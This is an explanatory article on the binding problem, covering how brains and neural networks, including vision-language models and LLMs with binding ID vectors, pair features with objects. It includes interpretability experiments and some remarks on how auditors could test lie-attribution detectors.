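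Roelfsema makes a similar distinction. A neuron that represents zebras responds to many different pictures of them, so its activity can't show which contours in a particular picture belong to the animal. Roelfsema attributes that grouping to the slower spread of enhanced firing described earlier. He also reports that an artificial network, the image generator DALL·E 2, handled familiar objects but not an unusual pairing. When he asked it for a blue zebra and a red giraffe, it drew a red zebra and a blue giraffe.

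### Mixed selectivity

Few neurons in the higher areas of the brain respond to a single feature. Most have mixed selectivity, which means that their firing depends on several features at once. Whether this helps with binding depends on how the features combine. Suppose a monkey considers two offers of juice, one on the left and one on the right, and a neuron's response to each is

r = a·value + b·side,

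where side is −1 for left and +1 for right. If the responses to the two offers add up, the total is a(L + R), where L and R are the values of the left and right offers. Exchanging the offers leaves it unchanged. This neuron has linear mixed selectivity, and no number of such neurons would reveal which side had the better offer.

A neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity has an additional term:

r = a·value + b·side + c·value·side.

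The total is now a(L + R) + c(R − L), and the second term changes sign when the offers swap sides. Side only has to change how strongly the neuron responds to value. The neuron doesn't have to respond to just one combination, as a red-square cell would.

In *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (2023), Johnston, Fine and colleagues looked for this interaction in 929 neurons from five reward-related brain areas of six macaques. The monkeys saw two gambles, one after the other on opposite sides of a screen, and then chose one by looking at it. The size of the possible reward and the chance of winning it determined each gamble's value. In each area, a model with a nonlinear interaction between value and side was the best fit for 10% to 19% of the neurons.

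Johnston and colleagues estimated two directions, **p** and **q**, in the whole population's space of firing rates. Activity changes along **p** with the value of the left offer and along **q** with the value of the right offer, and both vectors have length one. If activity for both offers together is L**p** + R**q**, where L and R are the offers' values, the angle between **p** and **q** determines what a later stage can read.

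When **p** and **q** are the same, only the total L + R survives. When they are at right angles, a reader can recover each value separately, but a reader that has learned to estimate value from left offers gets no signal at all from right offers. With an inner product of 0.5 between the directions, that reader still gets half the signal, so some of what it has learned carries over. Both values also remain recoverable. If L = 8 and R = 2, the inner products of the activity with **p** and **q** are 9 and 6, and

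L = (9 − 0.5 × 6) / (1 − 0.5²) = 8.

However, this makes the estimate more sensitive to noise. Dividing by 1 − 0.5² raises its variance by a third, and with an inner product of 0.9 the variance would be about five times as high as without the division.

In all five areas, the two directions differed more than noise alone would explain. In every area except the posterior cingulate cortex, they were also more alike than unrelated directions would be. Johnston and colleagues call this arrangement semi-orthogonal and derived how it should affect errors. They split the differences between activity patterns into a linear part, which is the same for value on both sides, and a nonlinear part, which is specific to each combination. The rate of misbinding, where a decoder attaches a value to the wrong side, depends only on the nonlinear part. Errors in transferring a value code from one side to the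 other become rarer as the linear part grows and more common as the nonlinear part grows.

Most of the recorded areas fell between generalisation and binding, with predicted rates of both errors below chance. The ventral striatum leaned towards generalisation, and the posterior cingulate towards binding. A classifier trained on left offers and tested on right ones made almost exactly the transfer errors the theory predicted. The misbinding rates are only predictions, though, because the researchers derived them from responses to one offer at a time.

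When the monkeys had to remember the first offer while viewing the second, the directions for the two offers' values were fully at right angles. This separates the values well but loses the advantage for generalisation, and Johnston and colleagues found the result surprising.

They also compared neural activity on trials with good and bad choices. In the orbitofrontal and posterior cingulate cortex, the signal for which side had the better offer was weaker before bad choices, while the signal for whether the first or second offer was better was not significantly weaker. If the monkeys had misjudged the values, both signals should have been weaker, so the result suggests that they mixed up the sides instead. But the evidence comes from only six recording sessions in one area and two in the other, and a third area, with four sessions, showed no such effect.

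The same tension appears in theories of artificial networks. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* cites work, including *Bound by semanticity* (2025), on the idea that sharing representations helps a system generalise but makes items interfere with each other when the system processes them at once.

### Does Qwen2.5-VL use a compositional code?

Haputhanthri and colleagues tested which kind of code Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses. They made images that each showed one letter, in one of four colours and one of four shapes, and placed each of the 16 combinations at 81 positions. For each combination, they averaged the model's vectors at the letter's position, then calculated the similarity between every pair of averages.

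They compared the resulting 16 × 16 table with two ideal ones. In a conjunctive code, a red L is no more similar to a red T than to a blue T. In a compositional code, letters that share a colour or a shape have an intermediate similarity. The model's table correlated with the compositional ideal at r = 0.93 and with the conjunctive one at r = 0.63. These correlations were 0.83 and 0.56 for LLaVA-1.5, and 0.62 and 0.46 for Gemma-3-12B, so the compositional pattern fitted Gemma much less closely.

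The two ideal tables resemble each other because each combination is most similar to itself in both. If letters that share one feature have a similarity of 0.5 in the compositional table, the two tables correlate at about 0.63. A perfectly compositional model would therefore get the same score as Qwen, so the 0.63 doesn't mean that Qwen's code is partly conjunctive.

The 0.93 is good evidence against a purely conjunctive code, but it doesn't rule out a conjunctive component. Suppose each letter's vector is the sum of three orthogonal parts of equal length: one for colour, one for shape and one unique to the combination. The unique part would be enough to bind colour to shape, yet the code's similarity table would correlate with the compositional ideal at 0.97 and with the conjunctive ideal at only 0.80. A smaller unique part could be just as useful to the model and would be harder to detect.

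This happens in CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into single vectors so that matching ones end up close together. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that a sum of separate features explains up to 84% of the variance in CLIP's vectors for captions that describe two objects. They then subtracted the features' contribution and trained probes on the small remainder, which still contained the information about which features were paired. The probes could hardly identify the individual features any more, but they identified the objects 99% of the time from captions and 85% from images.

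The images also showed Qwen only one letter at a time, so there was only one way to pair colour with shape. The analysis describes the representations available to the model when several objects appear, and the overlap between similar letters is a plausible source of binding errors. Showing that the overlap causes these errors would require an experiment that varies it and counts how often the model swaps features between objects.

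### Why one red-square unit is not enough

A neuron that fires for a red square, but for no other coloured shape shown alone, may detect red squares, or it may fire whenever something red and a square are both present, even if the square is blue. The output neuron in Rosenblatt's example works in the second way. Only scenes with several objects can distinguish the two, so tests with single objects can't show that the brain uses such neurons to bind features.

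A unit that does detect a combination of features may still contribute nothing to binding. Nonlinear units with random connections often prefer some combinations to others. Uselis and colleagues could identify the objects in a scene 71% of the time by probing an untrained image encoder, compared with 96% for trained CLIP. Someone who searches thousands of units for a preference for red squares is likely to find one, whether or not the system uses it. A sparse autoencoder latent that seems to stand for a combination may also play no part in binding.

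Attention or some other mechanism could also pair the features first and pass the result to the detector. A red-square unit represents only red squares, whereas people can pair almost any colour with any shape the first time they see them together.

### Testing combinations the system has never seen

Testing a system on new combinations distinguishes the codes better than examining any single unit. The experimenter trains the system on some combinations of colour and shape, with every colour and every shape appearing in several of them, and then tests it on scenes containing only combinations left out of training. The wrong answer choices should swap features between the objects in the scene, so that recognising the features alone isn't enough to pick the right answer.

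| Code | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate features | Guesses between exchanges | Guesses between exchanges |
| One unit per trained combination | Correct | Fails |
| Combinations built by a general rule | Correct | Correct |

Uselis and colleagues ran this test on transformers they trained from scratch. One transformer encoded a scene of up to two objects, another encoded a description of an object or a feature, and training brought matching vectors together. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them before they could reliably recognise the rest. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. In the largest set, of 125,000 objects, accuracy on new objects jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen in training rose from 30% to 40%.

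They then asked what rule the successful models had learned. A sum of feature vectors predicted which features were present but not which belonged together. Adding a product of vectors fixed this. In its simplest form, a red square becomes

**u**(red) + **u**(square) + **v**(red) ∘ **v**(square),

where ∘ multiplies the two vectors number by number. The product is specific to the combination, but the system doesn't have to learn it separately, because it follows from the vectors for "red" and "square". It also takes no more room than a single feature, unlike the full multiplication table described at the start. The version that fitted best multiplied the features of both objects together. Across about 500 models, those that recognised new objects well were also those that a product described well.

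CLIP did badly on a related test. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from a list of the features in each object. For scenes of new objects, the predictions usually contained the right features, but a probe applied to the predicted image vectors identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. CLIP seems to combine features differently from one object to the next. This may be why it struggles to match an image with the caption that pairs the features correctly, even though each of its encoders preserves the pairing in some form.

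The controlled models used artificial scenes, and most read lists of symbols instead of images, although scene encoders trained on pixels also learned rules that were easy to approximate. Their success proves that a network can learn a general binding rule, but large language and vision models may not have learned one. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that generalising to new combinations also places demands on how a model represents the separate features. The two results are compatible because the rule above keeps a plain sum for recognising features and adds a product for pairing them.

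An experimenter can test whether a group of units does the binding by training a probe on those units alone, using familiar combinations, and then applying it unchanged to new ones. If the probe recovers the pairings, the units carry a general code. The next step is to disable the units while the system answers questions about the new scenes. If they do the binding, the system should pair colours with the wrong shapes more often but still be able to name the colours and shapes.

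An auditor could run the same test on statements in a conversation. The training data might include the user lying about money, the assistant lying about medicine, and each of them telling the truth about both, but never the assistant lying about money. In the test conversations, the assistant would lie about money and the user would make a truthful statement. The detector would be wrong if it identified the user as the liar. A detector that had only memorised the combinations in its training data would fail this test, even if it had done well on familiar combinations.

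## The dispute over whether there is a binding problem

The theories covered so far all assume that the brain represents features such as colour and shape separately enough to mix them up. Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, question that assumption and suggest that the binding problem "may be an artifact of theoretical assumptions". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The brain has to bind features only if it first processes them in separate modules, such as one area for colour and another for motion.
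2. Recordings, brain scans and brain injuries give no good evidence of such modules.
3. Deep networks recognise objects without separating features and rejoining them, so vision doesn't require it.
4. The experiments that seem to reveal a binding problem create it themselves, by showing people arbitrary combinations of features.

### Are colour, motion and shape separate in the brain?

The modular picture, with colour in V4 and motion in MT (also called V5), grew out of recordings in monkeys. Scholte and de Haan object that experimenters mostly tested each area for the property they expected to find there. Researchers who varied the orientation, length, direction and speed of a stimulus together in ferrets found that different combinations could activate the same neurons. Brain scans of people show similar overlap. MT and its neighbour V3A, both associated with motion, respond strongly to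 red–green changes, though only weakly to blue–yellow ones.

The classic patients also had broader problems than textbooks suggest. L.M., known for losing the ability to see motion after strokes on both sides of her brain, could still detect slow movement. She also had trouble with some stationary shapes and with copying complex figures. M.S., a standard case of colour blindness from brain damage, also struggled to recognise objects and faces.

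Scholte and de Haan rely most on their own study of more than 300 stroke patients, which tested eight features, including colour, shape, motion and texture. They report no consistent link between trouble perceiving any of these features and damage to a particular region, not even between colour and V4 or motion and MT. The study did find the expected link between damage to V1 or V2 and blind areas in the visual field, so it could detect at least some effects of lesion location.

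In *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence*, Arnold (2026) replies that the same stroke study linked selective motion deficits to damage in two regions, the right temporo-parietal junction and the right lateral occipital cortex. If so, "no consistent link" is too strong, although these are not the links that the modular picture predicted. The absence of the predicted links is also hard to interpret without knowing how many patients had damage in the relevant regions. *Mid-range visual deficits after stroke* found deficits in about 13% of patients for some features and 26% for motion. At similar rates, a group of 300 would include dozens of people with each deficit, but far fewer may have had damage centred on V4 or MT.

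The evidence against sealed modules is fairly strong overall, but the claim that binding is a problem only if there are modules is weaker. The sum red + square + blue + circle is the same whether the "red" and "square" neurons are centimetres apart or side by side, so what matters is whether the neurons' responses depend on which features occur together.

A brain-scanning study by JohnMark Taylor and Yaoda Xu illustrates the difference. As Taylor and Karakose-Akbiyik report in their symposium programme, Taylor and Xu could decode both colour and form from every region of the ventral pathway (the areas most involved in recognising objects) except one colour-sensitive region. But the regions tended to encode the two features independently rather than encoding particular conjunctions of them. The result shows that features can share the same tissue without being bound there, although scans average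 over many neurons and could miss a small number of cells that respond to combinations.

### What deep networks can show

According to Scholte and de Haan, deep networks avoid the binding problem because they never separate features in the first place. Units in early layers respond to local shapes and colours, and those in later layers to more complex combinations. The networks don't need a unit for every possible combination, probably because natural images contain only a fraction of them. Scholte and de Haan acknowledge that these networks can't keep a stable representation of an object while it is temporarily hidden.

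However, object recognition is a weak test of binding. A network can correctly label a photograph "zebra" without identifying which of two animals has the stripes. Vision language models are given questions that require this, and they sometimes attribute one object's features to another, so at least some deep networks have a binding problem.

It is also unclear how much these networks reveal about brains. Arnold thinks their architecture may be largely irrelevant to human vision because the networks don't face the same constraints. In Taylor and Xu's work, convolutional networks (a common type of image-recognition network) encoded colour and form more and more conjunctively in later layers, but the human ventral pathway generally showed no such increase.

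Simulations by Anne Sereno and Zhixian Han suggest that separating features can even help. The simulations compared networks with separate pathways for an object's identity and location to networks with a single pathway. The two-pathway networks were more accurate and took less time to train, and their advantage grew with the number of objects. If separation were the source of the binding problem, adding objects should have hurt the two-pathway networks more. These networks used a map of relative locations to match identities to places. When Sereno and Han tried maps of other attributes, such as luminance or orientation, location always worked best as long as the attributes were independent.

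### Natural scenes and laboratory displays

Scholte and de Haan also argue that binding experiments are circular. An experimenter who asks people to find a red cross among blue crosses and red Ts has already assumed that colour and shape are separate and must be joined. In nature, features predict each other; for example, certain colours go with the textures of fruit and leaves. People can detect objects in natural scenes within about 100 milliseconds. On this view, illusory conjunctions occur when a display breaks the regularities that vision normally relies on.

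Such regularities can be very informative. Suppose a system has registered yellow, red, a banana and an apple, but not which colour belongs to which fruit. If 90% of bananas are yellow and 1% are red, while 60% of apples are red and 10% are yellow, the usual pairing is

(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.1) = 540

times as likely as the reverse. The system would almost always be right without binding anything.

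But Scholte and de Haan's own introductory example is a red car and a blue bicycle. Cars and bicycles both come in red and blue, so the same calculation gives a ratio close to 1, even though the scene is an ordinary street. People still match each colour to the right object. Neurons that respond to combinations of colour and shape at one place might explain this, but then those neurons would be doing the binding, and the regularities would contribute little.

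Experience clearly matters. Peter Tse and colleagues found that with practice, searching for a conjunction becomes almost as efficient as searching for a single feature. But the improvement carried over to conjunctions people had not practised, so they must have learned more than which features go together.

### Specialisation without segregation

*Feature binding in biological and artificial vision* (2026), by Roelfsema and Thomas Serre, replied to the 2025 article. Scholte and de Haan answered in *Beyond binding: specialization without segregation* (2026). They summarise the reply as holding that the brain must generally bind features across segregated maps to perceive coherent objects.

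The answer is that areas specialise, but none is reserved for one feature. V4 contains patches that favour colour and patches that favour form, but both kinds encode position and contour. Neurons in MT respond strongly to motion but also carry information about depth. If damage to an area impairs one ability more than others, the area contributes a lot to that ability, but it may also have encoded other features.

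Scholte and de Haan also state that binding through attention, grouping and feedback is sometimes necessary. Their examples are objects that are camouflaged, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter, and tasks that involve judging a relation, such as whose hand is visible. In 2025 they had allowed that unusual combinations might need additional processing, but had presented binding itself as a doubtful notion. A display with a red square and a blue circle appears to fall under their exception, since being square doesn't make a shape likely to be red.

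The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how often the brain needs this process. Roelfsema and Serre consider it a normal part of seeing objects, while Scholte and de Haan think the first sweep of activity usually makes the right combinations available. Scholte and de Haan also think attention and feedback adjust a representation that already contains the combinations, whereas Roelfsema and Serre think the brain has to join features that start out separate. This difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the spread of enhanced firing that Roelfsema proposes also adjusts neurons that are already active, and Scholte and de Haan's 2025 account includes this spread too.

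The tests that Scholte and de Haan propose would not settle the disagreement. The two researchers predict that dense sampling of natural images will show that every specialised patch of cortex carries information about several features, with gradual changes from one patch to the next. That would count against sealed modules, but a population that encodes colour and shape independently could produce the same result. A better test would show ordinary scenes that contain the same features in different pairings, and check whether researchers can decode the pairing from the first 100 milliseconds of activity. Researchers could then block the later activity in animals. If binding is generally necessary, the animals should start attributing features to the wrong objects, even in familiar scenes.

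### The earlier round in 2012

In 2012, the psychologist Vincent Di Lollo called the feature-binding problem "ill-posed." According to Vigano's *Mechanisms of Visual Feature Binding* (2015), Di Lollo argued that features are never unbound in the first place, because neurons in early visual cortex respond to combinations of features and the brain processes a scene through re-entry, in which later areas send signals back to earlier ones. He also took the large number of competing theories as a sign that researchers were trying to solve a problem that didn't exist. Vigano thinks a variety of theories is normal in a developing field, and it is weak evidence either way.

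Di Lollo attributed binding errors to wrong expectations, which bias how the visual system interprets a scene. Holcombe and Clifford (2012), in *Failures to bind spatially coincident features*, countered that people shouldn't have any expectations about arbitrary pairs. Wolfe also rejected Di Lollo's position in *The binding problem lives on* (2012), and Di Lollo replied to him in the same journal issue.

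An experiment by Farshad Moradi and Shinsuke Shimojo shows that people can fail to bind features even when the features occupy the same place. The display alternated between two sets of dots that differed in colour and moved in opposite directions. Vigano reports that people could match colour to direction when the display alternated slowly, at 1.4 Hz, and also at 15 Hz, when they tend to see both sets at once as transparent surfaces. At around 5 Hz, their performance fell to chance. Each dot always had a colour and a direction, so neurons that respond to the combination should have received the input they respond to. Either these neurons did not respond well enough at that speed, or the rest of the brain could not use their signals.

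The brain may have to bind features after all, with re-entry as part of how it does so. In *Visual Feature Binding Requires Reentry*, people briefly saw six pairs of crossed bars, each with one white bar and one coloured bar, and had to report the orientation of the coloured bar in the pair marked by four dots. Sometimes the dots stayed on for 300 milliseconds after the bars had gone, which should disrupt re-entry. This made people worse at the task, but according to Vigano it did not make them worse at identifying single features. People apparently registered the features without registering which ones went together, which is hard to reconcile with Di Lollo's claim that features are never unbound.

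### Correct parts in wrong pairings

Even if the modular picture were entirely false, researchers would still have to explain why people report features that are present but pair them wrongly. If each unit in a system represented a whole object, the system could miss an object or mistake it for a similar one, but it would have no particular tendency to give one object the features of another in view.

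Arnold considers such errors the clearest evidence of a binding process and accuses Scholte and de Haan of ignoring some of the best examples. In one, red and green dots move in opposite directions at the centre of a display, and each colour moves the other way towards the edges. People who look at the centre tend to see the outer dots of each colour moving in the same direction as the central ones. Vigano notes that they can accurately tell which way each colour moves at the edges when there are no central dots. The error persists even when they pay attention to the outer dots, so Treisman's theory also has difficulty explaining it.

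Scholte and de Haan could reply that the visual system treats surfaces as continuing beyond the centre of gaze, as they usually do in nature. This might explain which wrong pairing people see. But the brain must still separate colour and motion at some stage before it can recombine them.

Two further kinds of evidence don't depend on modules. People can pair features correctly the first time they see them together, as mentioned earlier, and the brain can register a combination that a person doesn't perceive. After someone has looked at red horizontal and green vertical stripes, white stripes take on a tint that depends on their orientation. Related colour after-effects appear even when people were unaware of the original combination. The philosopher Quilty-Dunn argues that vision binds features in more than one way, and that some of this binding happens outside the limits of attention. A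 neuron that responds to a combination may therefore be evidence of one kind of binding without explaining how people report which colour belongs to which shape.

### When the auditor chooses the features

The charge of circularity applies more directly to neural networks, because an auditor decides which features to look for. Suppose a model has four units, one for each combination: *a* for a red square, *b* for a blue circle, *c* for a red circle and *d* for a blue square. An auditor who expects separate features might build these four probes:

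red = *a* + *c*, blue = *b* + *d*, square = *a* + *d*, circle = *b* + *c*.

The probes work perfectly on single objects. For a red square with a blue circle, *a* and *b* are 1 and all four probes read 1. For a red circle with a blue square, *c* and *d* are 1 and all four probes again read 1. The model's units distinguish the two scenes perfectly, but the auditor might conclude from the probes that the model has lost the pairing.

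It may also be unclear what counts as a feature. Huang and colleagues remark in *Formalizing the Binding Problem* that objects at one level can be features at another. A wheel is an object with its own colour and shape, and also a feature of a car. Similarly, a false claim in a conversation has a topic and a degree of confidence, and is also part of what the speaker did. An auditor who finds that a model correctly links "false" and "money" has learned that it represents a false claim about money, but not whether it represents who made the claim.

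An auditor can guard against assuming the wrong list of parts by asking the model about the scenes. If it correctly says which shape is red in both, the pairing of colour and shape is somewhere in its activations, and the auditor needs different probes. If it regularly gives the colour of the other shape, it is failing to pair them correctly, whatever features it uses internally. The auditor still chooses the question, but the good reasons for asking who lied don't depend on any theory of the model's parts.

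Regularities can also hide a failure. If users tell most of the lies, a model that attributes every lie to the user will usually be right. An auditor therefore has to include unlikely pairings and report the results for them separately, even if Scholte and de Haan are right that arbitrary displays exaggerate how often people make binding errors in daily life.

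## Vectors that link entities to attributes

A transformer has no spikes to synchronise, but it could mark "Alice" and "Laos" as a pair by adding matching tags to their vectors. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found good evidence that language models do something like this, and call the tags binding ID vectors. A tag marks which entity (here, a person) goes with which attribute (here, a country) without describing either. Alice is invented, so a model can't have learned where she lives in training, and the pairing has to be in its activations.

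On their account, each activation is the sum of a content vector and a tag. For "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", the four activations are

Alice + **e**₀,  Laos + **a**₀,  Bob + **e**₁,  Peru + **a**₁,

where each word stands for its content vector. The tags for people and countries can be different vectors, as long as the model treats **e**₀ as matching **a**₀ and **e**₁ as matching **a**₁. To answer where Alice lives, it finds the tag on "Alice", looks for the country with the matching tag, and outputs "Laos".

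### Exchanging the tags

If this is right, changing the tags should change the answer even though the words stay the same. Adding **a**₁ − **a**₀ to the activation at "Laos" and subtracting it from the one at "Peru" gives

Laos + **a**₁,  Peru + **a**₀,

and the model should now answer that Alice lives in Peru. Exchanging the tags on the two names should have the same effect. Exchanging both sets should restore the original answer, because "Alice" and "Laos" would then match again, this time through **e**₁ and **a**₁.

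Researchers can't observe a tag apart from its content, but they can easily estimate the difference between two tags. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the activation at the first country in one text from the activation at the second country in another, and averaged the differences over 500 samples. The countries varied at random, so their content cancelled out. They then tested LLaMA-30B on texts in which each person "lives in the capital city of" some country, and asked it for the city. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that was correct for the original text.

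| Tags exchanged | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Countries and names | 97% | 99% |
| Countries and names, using random vectors of the same length | 97% | 100% |

The double exchange is the most convincing result because it alters more activations than either single exchange. If the single exchanges had merely damaged the model, accuracy should have stayed low after the double exchange. Random vectors had almost no effect even when the researchers changed only the countries or only the names.

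The exchanged pairing also affects later reasoning. In a harder test with LLaMA-65B, the question listed people's favourite colours by city, and the model had to work out a person's colour from the country in the text. Exchanging one set of tags lowered its accuracy from 73–79% to 24–28%, and exchanging both sets brought it back to 71–77%.

### How widely the tags work

Tags from one task often work in another. Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags from texts about three people, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33%), and then added tag differences they had estimated elsewhere. Differences from the same task restored accuracy to 88%, those from a task about people's favourite foods to 80%, and those from a task about coloured shapes to 71%. With random vectors, accuracy was 31%.

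Another source task used sentences of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively", and its tags gave 87%. This shows that the tags don't only mark that two words share a clause.

The tags also seem to occupy a continuous space. Mixtures of two tags usually worked as new tags, but when the tags on two pairs were too similar, accuracy fell to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two people. Exchanges worked more reliably in larger models of both families the researchers tested, LLaMA and Pythia. Feng and colleagues later used these vectors to build a probe-based monitor.

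Multiple-choice questions were an exception. Tulu-13B read options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before a film review, then chose a letter. Feng and Steinhardt replaced only the activations at the end of the word "Negative" and the space after it, using activations from a text with the letters exchanged. These tokens are identical in both texts, so if the model used tags, they should hold the same content and the same tag. Yet replacing their activations almost completely switched the answer. The model had evidently stored the letter and the option together in a conjunctive code.

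### Do the tags only record order?

Averaging over many texts removes the particular countries from the tag difference, but it keeps everything else that distinguishes a second country from a first one, including the order of mention. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Large Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) found that the tag mostly encodes this order.

The researchers gave Llama2-7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes. One list began with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. Using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, they found a direction in the middle layers along which the boxes were arranged in the order they were mentioned. They then moved the vector for the first box along this direction in equal steps. Over six steps, the model's answer for Box Z changed from coffee to the stone,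 the map, the map again, the string, the watch and the meat. The fourth object, a coat, never came up, so a step doesn't correspond exactly to a place in the list. On average, though, each object's score peaked at about the expected number of steps.

Dai and colleagues separated order of mention from position in the text by adding filler. An opening such as "I will find out that" moves every later word along without changing the order. The coordinate along the tag direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. This agrees with an earlier test in which Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information so that the two names appeared to trade places in the text, and the model's answers barely changed.

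Another result from Dai and colleagues casts some doubt on the idea that the tags represent a relation. They kept the words in order but put them in sentences that no longer placed anything in a box, such as "I see apple, cup and hair, somewhere else there is Box E". The coordinates of the objects and boxes were still highly correlated, though less than before. An auditor who took matching tags as proof of a relation could therefore wrongly conclude that the text puts the apple in Box E.

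Feng and Steinhardt's tag experiments can't separate order from binding either, because the first entity always goes with the first attribute, even in the sentences with "respectively". "Alice and Bob live in Laos and Peru, but not in that order" would be a better test. If the tags follow the meaning, the tag for "Alice" should match the tag for "Peru".

Order also isn't enough when each person has several attributes, such as a home and a job. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that a small part of the activation at an attribute encodes both the entity the attribute belongs to and the relation between them, like the row and column of a table. A linear method recovered both almost perfectly in Llama3-8B-Instruct and several other models, though this alone doesn't show that the models use this information.

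### Longer lists

With two pairs, each is either first or last, and with three, only one is in the middle. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 and found that order alone no longer explained the answers. They distinguish three ways to retrieve an item:

- Positional retrieval looks for a place in the list, such as the second pair.
- Lexical retrieval looks for the pair that contains the word in the question, such as "Alice".
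- Reflexive retrieval follows a pointer that leads directly to the answer word.

Transformers need something like reflexive retrieval because information in them flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. If the text is "Alice lives in Laos" and the question is who lives in Laos, the model can't search for a name whose vector contains "Laos", since it computed the vector at "Alice" before reaching "Laos". Instead, it can copy a pointer to "Alice" into the vector at "Laos", and from there to the end of the question.

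All three methods normally give the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts for which each method gives a different one. Here is a version with people and countries.

| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Alice, Laos | Bob, Laos |
| Pair 2 | Bob, Peru | Alice, Chad |
| Pair 3 | Carol, Chad | Carol, Peru |
| Pair 4 | Dan, Fiji | Dan, Fiji |
| Question | Where does Dan live? | Where does Alice live? |

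The experimenter runs the model on the second text, takes the vector at the last token just before the model retrieves the answer, and copies it into the run on the first text. If the vector means "second pair", the model should answer "Peru". If it means "the pair with Alice", the model should answer "Laos", and if it points to "Chad", the model should answer "Chad". If copying the vector has no effect, the model would still answer "Fiji".

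In lists of 20 groups, the small model Gemma-2-2B relied almost entirely on positional retrieval for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, positional retrieval accounted for about 20% of its answers. Many of the answers that none of the three methods predicted were items close to the intended position. Lexical retrieval mattered most when the answer came last in its group, and reflexive retrieval mattered most when it came first. The positional signal for middle groups weakened as the list grew from 3 groups to 20. Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters showed the same general pattern on two tasks, and two of them also showed it on eight other tasks.

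The researchers tested whether the "pointer" in reflexive retrieval is just the answer itself by copying in a vector from a second text whose answer did not appear in the first. The model didn't produce the missing word, so the vector must have held a pointer with no target in the first text. When they copied the vector from one layer later, after retrieval had begun, the model did produce the word.

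Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three methods in a formula for the score of item *i*:

score(*i*) = w_pos · N(*i*; *p*, σ²) + w_lex · [*i* = *l*] + w_ref · [*i* = *r*].

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the places in the list that positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval point to, and each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on *p*, with a width σ that depends on *p* and is greatest for middle items. The weights w_lex and w_ref also vary with the place in the list. Converting the scores to probabilities predicts how often the model will choose each item.

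The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B on a task about musicians and their instruments, using the 8,000 combinations of *p*, *l* and *r*. On held-out combinations, its predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. The paper's figure of 95% agreement refers to this similarity, not accuracy, and covers only this model and task, not all nine models and ten tasks. Fits to a second task and a second model showed similar trends. A formula with only an exact positional pointer scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for predicting that every item is equally likely.

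These experiments force the three signals to disagree, which ordinary text does not. When the researchers made the positional signal agree with one of the others, the model consistently chose the item both signals indicated. Models may therefore usually get the middle of a list right even when the positional signal is blurred. But because of that blurring, an auditor who swaps only the order tags in a long list may see little change in the answers and wrongly conclude that the model has no tags. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a way to find the order signal and the lexical signal separately inside attention heads, which would let an auditor change either or both.

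As the researchers added filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total, lexical retrieval weakened and the positional signal almost disappeared for early items other than the first. They suggest this may help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

### What makes a network learn tags?

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". The actual sequences used arbitrary tokens instead of English words, in new pairings each time. Exchanging the tags that link entities to attributes switched the answer in 100% of cases, both in a transformer and in a plain multilayer network without attention.

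Tags depended on varied training data. The exchange worked 23% of the time with a vocabulary of only five tokens, and 44% of the time with a large vocabulary in which each token was always an entity or always an attribute. In a related pattern-completion task, some networks trained on predictable data answered almost perfectly on similar data but had hardly any tag-like mechanism. Correct answers on familiar material are therefore weak evidence that a network binds by tags. The binding task had only two pairs, so it can't show whether such networks would also learn lexical and reflexive retrieval.

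### When the facts change

In a story, Alice may live in Laos and later exchange homes with Bob. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied a simple case of such a change in two Gemma and two Llama models. In their prompts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. They then instruct the model to swap the items in R and S, and ask what Box R contains.

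Since information only flows forward, the model can't change the activations at the original sentences. It could store the new pairings as soon as it processes the sentence about the swap, or it could keep the old pairings and apply the swap only when a question requires it.

Oh and Demberg's results favour the second option. They copied activations between texts that differed in one detail and found that information about the sock reached the answer directly from where the text first mentioned it, without passing through an updated record for Box R. Copying the activation at the end of the swap sentence mainly affected the answer about one box, whereas copying the one just before the answer affected the answers about all the boxes, and more strongly. The models seem to encode the swap and then use it to redirect the search.

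In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions correctly. The full model answered all of them correctly, and random sets of 38 heads were correct on 34%, about the same as guessing among three objects.

One group of these heads acts as a pointer, mainly passing on where to look for the answer. When the researchers copied the group's attention pattern from a text whose answer was in a different place, the score of the object at that place rose by 6.79. When the other text had the same arrangement but different objects, the score of that text's new object rose by only 0.26.

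An attention head weights each earlier position by comparing its key vector with the current position's query vector. If the head compares tags, changing the tag in the query or the tags in the keys should redirect its attention, and changing both should cancel out. In Gemma-2-9B, the item that received the most attention switched in 47% of cases after a change to the query, 31% after a change to the keys and 12% after both, compared with 6% after a random change.

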